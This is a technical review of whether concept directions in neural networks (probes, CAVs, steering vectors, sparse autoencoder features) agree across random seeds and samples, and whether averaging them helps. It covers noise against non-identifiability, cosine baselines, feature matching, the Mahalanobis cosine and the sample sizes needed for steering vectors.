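# Do concept directions agree across random seeds, and does averaging them help?

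## What is a concept direction, and what changes between runs?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as deception or toxicity. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. For a language model, this is usually the residual-stream vector at one token, which typically has several thousand entries. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual-stream vector as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Given a direction w and an activation h, a researcher can measure the concept in h by computing the dot product w·h, or can try to change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of w to h.

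Suppose two people follow the same recipe to find a direction for deception in the same model, and they get vectors that point different ways. Both vectors may be rough estimates of one underlying direction, and a larger set of examples would bring them together. Or many directions may satisfy the recipe equally well and each person has found one of them, in which case more examples would not help. You can't tell which from the two vectors alone. It depends on how the recipe works and on what differed between the two runs (complete executions of the recipe).

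The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, deciding how high the cosine must be to count as agreement is harder than it looks.

### Why a direction?

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back at least to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The difference behaves like a gender direction that can be added to the vectors of other words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2022) with the modern formulation, that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. The weak form of this hypothesis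 covers only some of the features a network uses, and the strong form covers all of them. The strong form has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so a single direction captures only part of it.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The same applies to comparisons between runs, since two people who read different layers, or who mean different things by "deception", are not following the same procedure.

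### How researchers make a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher collects examples with the concept and examples without it, runs each one through the model, records the activation at the chosen layer, averages within each group and subtracts. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) write this as v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and the division sets the length to 1. The examples often come in pairs. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair high in the trait and the other low, and averages the 50 differences. This method involves no training, so the same examples give the same vector every time.

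A similar method takes the first principal component of the paired differences, meaning the line along which they vary most. Its result can differ greatly from that of averaging. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Averaging returns that vector, but the principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary.

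A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect the concept. The common choice is logistic regression, which models the probability that the concept is present as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The concept direction is w divided by its length.

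Even with unlimited data, a probe and a difference of means can point in different directions, because the probe's direction also depends on how widely the examples spread within each class. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the class means differ by (1, 1), the difference of means points along (1, 1). If the variance within each class is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation, dividing each coordinate of that difference by its variance gives (1/4, 1), about 31 degrees away. This is the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates the classes. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression estimates the same direction when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. So disagreement between two methods is not evidence that either is unstable.

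A language model's activations often have more dimensions than a probe has training examples, so a flat boundary can usually separate those examples perfectly. Once it does, making w longer always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. Practitioners therefore add a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, which gives the loss exactly one lowest point. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of w tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

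A concept activation vector, or CAV, is also a classifier's direction, but it separates concept examples from randomly drawn ones. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes the procedure, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The researcher gathers a fixed set of inputs that clearly show the concept, such as pictures of striped things, and draws a second set at random from the training data. A linear classifier then learns to tell the activations of the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. The original software trains a support vector machine, while other versions use logistic regression or subtract the means. Concept examples are scarce, often around 50, while random ones are plentiful, so what counts as "not striped" depends on which pictures were drawn.

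A steering vector is any vector v that someone adds to activations to change a model's behaviour, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. It can come from a difference of means or from gradient descent. For gradient descent, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen and starts from a random v with small Gaussian entries. Each training step draws a prompt and a desired response, runs the model with αv added at one layer, computes how improbable that response is under the model, and adjusts v (and, in this method, α as well) to make it more probable. *ChainSearch* (2026) states the aim as finding the v that minimises the summed loss of M(hᵢ + v) on the answers aᵢ, where M is the frozen model. This objective doesn't compare activations with and without the concept, so any vector that produces the right outputs satisfies it.

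### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

The recipes so far begin with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces many directions at once, and a researcher attaches concepts to them afterwards. It is a small network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ here is a function that sets many entries to zero. A decoder turns the list back into an activation, x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the learned vectors, called the dictionary. A feature is one of these vectors together with the rule for when it is active, and the list of strengths for one input is its code. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of vectors, more than the number of entries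 in the activation.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)). The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises codes with too much activity, commonly by the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) can be rebuilt exactly as three times the first vector plus four times the second, with total strength 7, or as five times the third, with total strength 5. The penalty favours the latter code, which has only one active feature. In a TopK SAE, the encoder instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly.

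The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text to collect activations, gives the encoder and decoder random starting weights, and adjusts the weights batch by batch. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, train dictionaries of 32,768 vectors on activations from 8 billion tokens. To get a direction for deception, the researcher must then find a feature that is active on deceptive text and take its decoder vector. Bao and colleagues point out that the dictionary may not contain the desired concept.

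### What can differ between two runs

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, but studies differ in which choices it fixes. In Paulo and Belrose's SAE experiments, the seed sets only the starting weights, and every run sees the same data in the same order. In Wenkmann and Garreau's work on CAVs, runs differ mainly in which random examples are drawn. Comparing seeds therefore tests different things in the two studies. The table shows which differences between runs can change each kind of direction.

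| What differs | Difference of means | Regularised logistic probe | CAV | Gradient-trained steering vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, chiefly the random ones | Yes | Yes |
| Data order | No | No, if training converges | Depends on the classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Starting weights | Has none | No, if training converges | Depends on the classifier | Yes | Yes |
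| Prompt wording | Yes | Yes | Yes, for text | Yes | Through the training text and the choice of feature |
| Training of the model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seed affects a difference of means or a regularised logistic regression mainly by changing which data are selected. The order of the examples doesn't change an average, and the regularised logistic loss has the same single minimum wherever training starts. For CAVs, the seed's effect depends on the classifier. The original CAV classifier is a support vector machine trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can stop at slightly different solutions.

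SAEs and gradient-trained steering vectors have no such guarantee. Paulo and Belrose trace the seed-dependence of SAEs to a loss with many local optima, points where every small change increases the loss, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. Starting weights and data order can determine which optimum a run reaches. The order of features in an SAE's dictionary can also differ between runs, but this is harmless because the order is arbitrary. Feature 12 in one SAE may be feature 6,024 in another, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features first.

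Unlike other changes between runs, changing the prompt wording can change which vector is being estimated. Karlekar and colleagues give the example of harmful requests, which can be direct or disguised as role-play or a hypothetical. A difference of means converges to one vector given enough direct requests, and may converge to another given enough role-play requests. If they differ, more examples of each style would make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together.

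Retraining the language model from new starting weights is an even larger change, because it also changes the coordinates of activation space. The seventeenth entry of an activation in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth entry in the other, so raw cosines between the two models' directions mean little without a map from one space to the other.

### Estimation noise and non-identifiability

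*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, separates estimation error from non-identifiability and counts variance across seeds as estimation error. That seems too broad for directions, because changing the seed can also expose non-identifiability. It is more useful to define estimation noise narrowly, as the part of the difference between runs that shrinks as the runs use more data, because they all estimate one well-defined target. Non-identifiability means that several different answers satisfy the stated criterion equally well, so using more data of the same kind would not single one out.

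Estimation noise can make two runs give different directions even when the true direction is the same. Consider a case where activations have two coordinates, the true difference of means is (1, 0), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. With eight examples per class, each coordinate of the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/8) = 0.5. One run might give (1.2, 0.5) and another (0.9, −0.4), which are 47 degrees apart. With 800 examples per class, the standard error drops to 0.05, and a typical estimate lies within about three degrees of the true direction.

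A steering vector is non-identifiable when different vectors minimise the training loss equally well. Suppose a model's later layers respond only to the sum of a steering vector's two coordinates, a and b, and the desired behaviour appears when that sum is 2. The loss is (a + b − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 2. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, so a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and a run that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). Both runs reach zero loss, but their vectors are perpendicular. Even a hundred times as many training examples would not make the runs agree, because each example adds a loss that is minimised on the same line.

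Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs across all prompts and strengths. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the outputs unchanged, so the vector is not identifiable, but the data still determine the sum a + b. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) explains that the same can happen in differential-equation models in biology, where certain combinations of parameters can be recovered even when the individual parameters cannot. A new kind of measurement or an added assumption helps recover the individual parameters in those models.

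Real cases are often less clear-cut. If the valley floor slopes very gently, a unique best answer exists, but finding it may take more data than anyone has. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* draws this distinction between flat and shallow likelihood profiles, and notes that where to draw the line is partly a choice. Local optima add another complication. Two SAE runs may end at different losses, in which case the run with the higher loss is the worse solution by the SAE's own training criterion.

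A unique optimum also doesn't settle what a direction means. If we add a small penalty on length to the steering example, every run ends near (1, 1), the shortest vector in the valley, so the runs agree because of the penalty. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a version of this for deception probes. In a game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally trials, "the true bit" and "the answer the task prescribes" are identical labels. A regularised probe fitted to those trials alone has one optimum and will come out the same every time, but we can't tell from the labels which of the two it measures. Trials with the rival would separate them, because there the prescribed answer differs from the true bit.

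Whether averaging helps depends on which of these cases holds. The two noisy arrows from the first example, (1.2, 0.5) and (0.9, −0.4), average to (1.05, 0.05), which is much closer to the truth than either. In the flat valley, (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which works no better than the original two, and there is no more reason to call it the real direction. It works only because the valley is straight. If the good solutions lay on a circle of radius 1, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle and is not a solution.

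## How can one tell whether two directions agree?

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Its square is the share of u's squared length that lies along v, so at a cosine of 0.7 about half of that squared length is perpendicular to v. Whether a given cosine is high depends partly on the cosine that two unrelated directions would have.

### What chance alone produces

Rotating the whole space changes no angles, so we can take v to be the first coordinate axis. If u has length 1, the cosine is then u's first coordinate, and the squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d, so the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d and is as often negative as positive. For d = 4,096, that size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

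Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random directions cluster around 90 degrees and that their distribution approaches a normal curve as the number of dimensions grows. It is therefore reasonable to measure how far an angle is from 90 degrees in standard deviations. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that in 768 dimensions the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, and over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero.

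On this scale, a cosine of 0.25 in 4,096 dimensions is 16 standard deviations from zero, so the two directions are almost certainly related. But they are also about 75 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 6% of the other's squared length. Papers can therefore accurately describe the same result as either far above chance or nearly perpendicular.

The 1/√d figure assumes that directions spread evenly over all dimensions, but activations don't. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes that chance cosines should vary more when the data vary unevenly, and that the inverse of the variance of these cosines gives an effective number of dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts this number below 100 for activations with 8,192 entries. If someone labeled such activations at random, took a difference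 of means, and repeated this with new random labels, the cosine between the two directions would typically be around 0.1 or more, compared with 0.011 from the formula. A cosine of 0.25 would then no longer be remarkable. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction therefore gives a safer baseline than the formula.

A shared offset can also raise cosines. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they subtracted the overall mean. An offset can affect directions built from raw activations in this way, but not a difference of means, because the offset cancels in the subtraction.

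### Comparing two dictionaries

Before comparing two SAEs, researchers match their features, usually in one of two ways. One-to-one matching pairs each feature in the first dictionary with a different feature in the second, choosing the pairs to maximize the sum of their cosine similarities. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently. Nearest-neighbour matching is simpler and pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if that one is already paired with another feature.

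Here are the cosines between two dictionaries, A and B, with three features each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three cosines are 0.80 or higher, so the result does not show that B2 has no close counterpart. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for cosines of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A would also have shown that B2 has no close counterpart, since its nearest neighbour is A2, with a cosine of only 0.30. To avoid this problem, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour.

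The choice of matching method seems to matter little in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that it left the share of matched features essentially unchanged. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 98% of the features matched by either of the two methods were matched by both.

How to summarise the matched cosines matters more. Song and colleagues match features one-to-one, average the absolute values of the cosines, and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. Taking absolute values treats a vector and its negative as the same feature. That is right for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, but questionable for an SAE whose feature strengths cannot be negative. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAE features and drops it only for principal components.

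The other common summary is the share of features whose match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose apply the threshold to the decoder vectors and again to the encoder vectors, which determine how strongly each feature responds to an activation. They also require both matchings to choose the same partner. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that this last condition is weak by itself, because the algorithm assigns the best available partner even when that partner is a poor match.

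In the example above, PW-MCC is (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.72, and two of the three features pass the threshold. A third dictionary whose matched cosines with A were all 0.72 would have the same PW-MCC, but every feature would pass. This is despite dictionary B containing two of A's features fairly precisely and lacking only one, while the third dictionary has nothing within 43 degrees of any of them. If the third dictionary's cosines were all 0.69 instead, PW-MCC would fall only to 0.69, but the share of features that pass would drop from 100% to zero. The full list of matched cosines is more informative than either number.

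Both summaries describe a pair of dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues define a single feature's reappearance probability as the chance that a new run, with different starting weights, contains a feature whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. They estimate this by training many SAEs on the same data, choosing one as the anchor, and taking the fraction of the others that contain such a feature. A feature that reappears in 76 of 95 other runs has an estimated probability of 0.8. They call a feature stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below. Raising the cosine threshold reduced the share of stable features in every type of SAE they tested, though the types ranked roughly the same by that share.

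A threshold of 0.7 is well above chance, even when each feature is matched to the closest one in a large dictionary. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of F such cosines is roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above zero. The best chance match for one feature is therefore about √(2 ln F / d). For F = 16,384 and d = 768, this gives 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. The highest cosine between any two of 16,384 random directions in this space is larger, about 0.22, by a theorem of Cai and colleagues. Uneven variance or a shared offset would raise these figures, but probably not to 0.7 unless the effect were severe.

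### Weighting by the data

Two perpendicular directions can give nearly the same scores, so the angle between directions may be the wrong measure for someone who uses them as detectors. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they give the activation (12, 1) scores of 13 and 11, and (−9, 1) scores of −8 and −10. The scores are close because the probes differ only in the second coordinate, which varies little.

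The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. In the example, it equals (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, while the ordinary cosine is zero.

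Two probes can also have a high cosine but produce opposing scores. On the same data, the probes (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.83, well above the usual threshold for a match. Their scores have a correlation of (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8, so the examples one probe ranks highest tend to be those the other ranks lowest.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a probe transfers. They trained logistic probes for truthfulness on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using datasets that covered five kinds of truth, such as logical, fictional and ethical, and several kinds of lying, including lies that flatter the user's stated opinion. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe on one and measured its AUROC on the other (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one). They then measured the cosine between that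 probe and a probe trained on the second dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), extended the test to 24 datasets and three models. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was above 0.93 in every condition, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06, on a group of standard language benchmarks for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. On those benchmarks, a version that used each coordinate's variance but ignored the correlations between coordinates did no better than the ordinary cosine, so the full covariance matrix is needed.

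The same paper proves why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the gap between the class means along a probe's direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If each class's scores are normal, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Mahalanobis cosine between the probe and the best possible probe for the test data approaches s/√(4 + s²) as the classes become easier to separate. At s = 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, while AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. Both curves flatten at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line.

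The proof needs several conditions:

- The two classes are equally common in the test data.
- Each class's scores along the probe are normal. Simulations suggest that the result survives clear violations of this.
- The reference probe is the Fisher discriminant, or close to it, as a logistic probe usually is.
- Σ includes the spread between the classes as well as within them.
- The classes are far apart along the reference direction. Otherwise each dataset has a line of its own, with its own slope.

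The condition on the reference probe is the most restrictive one for comparing concept directions, because many published directions are differences of means. R² dropped from 0.98 to 0.79 when those were the references, and to 0.83 when only the within-class covariance was used.

Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can measure AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for defining agreement between detectors than for predicting AUROC.

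Two probes' scores could correlate strongly without agreeing about the concept, for example because both respond to the length of the text. The dimensions with the most variance may also have little to do with the concept. For example, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, compared each activation with its nearest neighbours to identify which of 30 personas a model was playing. In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting the comparison to ten dimensions taken from a trained probe raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.91, while using the ten dimensions with the most variance lowered AUROC to 0.75.

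### Four levels of agreement

Two runs can therefore agree in at least four ways. They can give the same vector, ignoring length, or sets of vectors that span the same subspace. Their directions can also produce the same scores on test data, up to scale and a constant, or have the same effect on the model's behaviour when added to activations. The table shows whether the kind of agreement in each row guarantees the kind in each column.

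| | Same vector | Same subspace | Same scores | Same steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same vector** | – | Yes | Yes for probes, no for SAE features | Yes, at equal strength, layer and tokens |
| **Same subspace** | No | – | No | No |
| **Same scores on test data** | No | No | – | No |
| **Same steering effect** | No | No | No | – |

The entries marked "yes" hold for identical vectors but may fail for vectors that are only similar. For example, the probes with a cosine of 0.83 had opposing scores.

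SAE features are an exception because the activation rule can differ even when the vector is the same. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much the rule matters in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of several hundred features, Li subtracted the feature's contribution from the model's activations and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. As a check, Li copied each SAE and reassigned the activation rules among its features while leaving every decoder vector in place. None of the 640 pairs tested this way passed, even though each had a decoder cosine of exactly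 1.

Li also gives a formula, 1 + r² − 2rcρ, for the mismatch at the layer where the subtraction happens. Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if two features are active in exactly the same places (ρ = 1) and we choose the most favourable r, the mismatch is 1 − c². At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, that is 0.51, twice the limit Li sets for the mismatch at the output. A cosine of 0.7 may therefore be good evidence that two features are related, but it is too low to treat them as interchangeable.

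Agreement on a subspace is weaker still. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), though each vector in one pair is at least 45 degrees from both vectors in the other. Two directions in a shared plane can be perpendicular, with unrelated scores and different effects. To measure this kind of agreement, Gerasimov and colleagues take the r leading dimensions of one run's vectors and compute how much of the variance in another run's vectors those dimensions capture. In a d-dimensional space, a random subspace of r dimensions captures r/d of a vector's squared length on average, so high overlap means little when r is close to d. An entire dictionary usually has more vectors than the space has dimensions and can span the whole space. Any two dictionaries that do so would agree perfectly on the subspace.

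How well two probes' scores agree depends on the dataset. The scores of the perpendicular probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) had a correlation of 0.98 on data that varied mostly along the first coordinate. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the data vary mostly along the second coordinate, the correlation is −0.98. When the data vary in every dimension, a correlation of exactly 1 means that the two vectors are parallel, but vectors whose scores have a correlation of 0.98 can still be perpendicular. Ghosh and colleagues report something similar for whole dictionaries. SAEs trained on a tenth of the data or less reconstructed activations almost as well as the full-data SAE, but their features matched its features far less well.

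A direction can also score well as a probe and still steer poorly. Steering adds the whole vector to the activations, including parts that barely affect a probe's score because they vary little in ordinary data. Ying and colleagues compared a general truth direction, which detects truth across many domains, with directions specific to one domain. They added each to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07, despite being the better all-round detector. These effects are small, and the factual questions favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual data.

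The converse fails in the flat-valley example from the previous section. Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) has exactly the same effect on the output, but as probes the two directions read different coordinates. If those coordinates vary independently, the probes' scores are uncorrelated.

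## How far does a direction move when the examples are redrawn?

If two samples of examples give different directions only because of estimation noise, the difference should shrink at a predictable rate as the samples grow. Researchers have measured this difference for CAVs, steering vectors and linear probes. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to a mean cosine of 0.25.

### Random examples and CAVs

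Wenkmann and Garreau hold the n concept examples fixed, draw N random examples from a pool, fit a CAV, and repeat with new draws. They measure variability by the trace of the CAV's covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of its coordinates. The trace is zero only if every run gives the same vector. For CAVs of length 1, the average cosine between two independent runs is 1 minus the trace.

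The simplest CAV is the mean of the concept examples minus the mean of the random examples. Only the random mean varies between runs, so the trace of the CAV's covariance across runs is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of activations in the random pool and N is the number of random examples. Using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

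Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove that its variance also falls as 1/N once N is large. If β_N is the CAV from N random examples and β_∞ is its limit, then √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. Besides a technical condition on the variances, the proof assumes that:

- the random examples surround the mean of the concept examples, so that some lie beyond it in every direction;
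- the classifier's intercept falls at the right rate to offset the growing number of random examples;
- β_N converges to a single vector, β_∞;
- extreme activations are rare, as they are when activations are bounded or Gaussian.

Convergence to a single vector is therefore an assumption of the theorem, not a conclusion. For penalised logistic regression it seems safe. Wenkmann and Garreau's equations imply that the limit satisfies

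β_∞ = (n/λ)(x̄ − z̃),

where x̄ is the mean of the concept examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, and z̃ is a weighted mean of the random pool in which an activation z has weight proportional to exp(β_∞·z). The limit is thus a kind of difference of means that gives more weight to the random examples that most resemble the concept. The equation has only one solution when λ is positive, because it locates the peak of a strictly concave function. A method whose loss has many optima offers no such reassurance, and the 1/N result can't be carried over to it.

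According to the equation, the limit depends only on the mean and number of the concept examples, the penalty, and the random pool. Redrawing the random examples changes none of these. Two people who use different sets of 50 striped pictures, or who draw from different pools, can therefore each get a very stable CAV that differs from the other's. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Wenkmann and Garreau also tested subsets of the concept examples and found that the CAVs varied less as the subsets grew.

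The limit is different for the hinge loss, which the original CAV software uses by default. This loss averages over all n + N examples, so the share of the n concept examples tends to zero as the number of random examples, N, grows. The limiting objective in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem therefore doesn't contain the concept examples. With enough random examples, and without reweighting the two classes, such a CAV would be very stable but would carry no information about the concept.

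The experiments cover four kinds of data:

- For images, the main model is ResNet-50, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".
- For tables, a small network predicts income from census data, and the concepts are "male" and "female".
- For text, BERT and SmolLM2-1.7B read film reviews, and the concepts are groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- For images combined with text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 use the same visual concepts as ResNet-50.

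Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs on separate draws, computed the trace, and repeated the procedure ten times. They report that variability falls roughly as 1/N in every setting. They also fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b would be zero if the decline were exactly 1/N. The table gives the fitted variance from these curves at one layer of ResNet-50 and one of BERT.

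| Method | ResNet-50, N = 30 | ResNet-50, N = 300 | BERT, N = 30 | BERT, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

If variance fell exactly as 1/N, each value at N = 300 would be a tenth of the value at N = 30. The difference of means comes close to that tenfold drop on ResNet-50 and matches it on BERT. With logistic regression, the variance falls only by a factor of two or three, and with the hinge loss it hardly falls on ResNet-50. The theorem concerns very large N, so 300 random examples may be too few for it to apply to the trained classifiers. These curves don't support a general rule that doubling N halves a CAV's variance, and extrapolating from them would be risky.

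Data order, which can affect the original software's classifier, could explain part of the remainder for the hinge loss. Wenkmann and Garreau did not vary it alone, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the sample. They did vary the seed for the classifier's starting weights in the census model and found nearly identical curves of variability against N, so the amount of sampling noise doesn't depend on the starting weights. This test did not directly compare two CAVs fitted to the same examples from different starting weights.

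To get a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using a difference of means with as many random examples as possible in one run. For scores computed from CAVs, they prefer averaging several runs.

### How many pairs does a steering vector need?

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each example is a question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The model reads the question with each answer appended, and the steering vector is the average difference between the two activations at the answer token in layer 13.

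For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 subsets of those pairs at each of several smaller sizes and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are somewhat higher than fresh examples would give, because each subset shares some of its sampling error with the reference.

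A companion paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples vary widely, but that vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples have cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. Each dataset has only 1,000 examples, so the largest samples probably overlapped considerably.

Some behaviours need many more pairs than others to give a stable direction. Let r be the average squared distance between one pair's difference and the mean difference, divided by the squared length of the mean. When the deviations spread over many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the mean, and steering vectors from two separate samples of n pairs have a cosine of about 1/(1 + r/n). Braun found that a typical single difference is about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable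 behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By Pythagoras's theorem, these ratios give an r of about 2² − 1 = 3 and 4² − 1 = 15. The formula gives the following cosines.

| Pairs in each sample | Most steerable (r = 3) | Least steerable (r = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Braun's measurements have the same pattern: vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged faster.

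To measure steerability, Braun added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 500 other prompts and recorded how quickly the model's preference between the two answers changed. Behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions were more steerable. They also had fewer prompts on which steering backfired, meaning it made the desired answer less likely. Steering backfired on about a third of prompts overall, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

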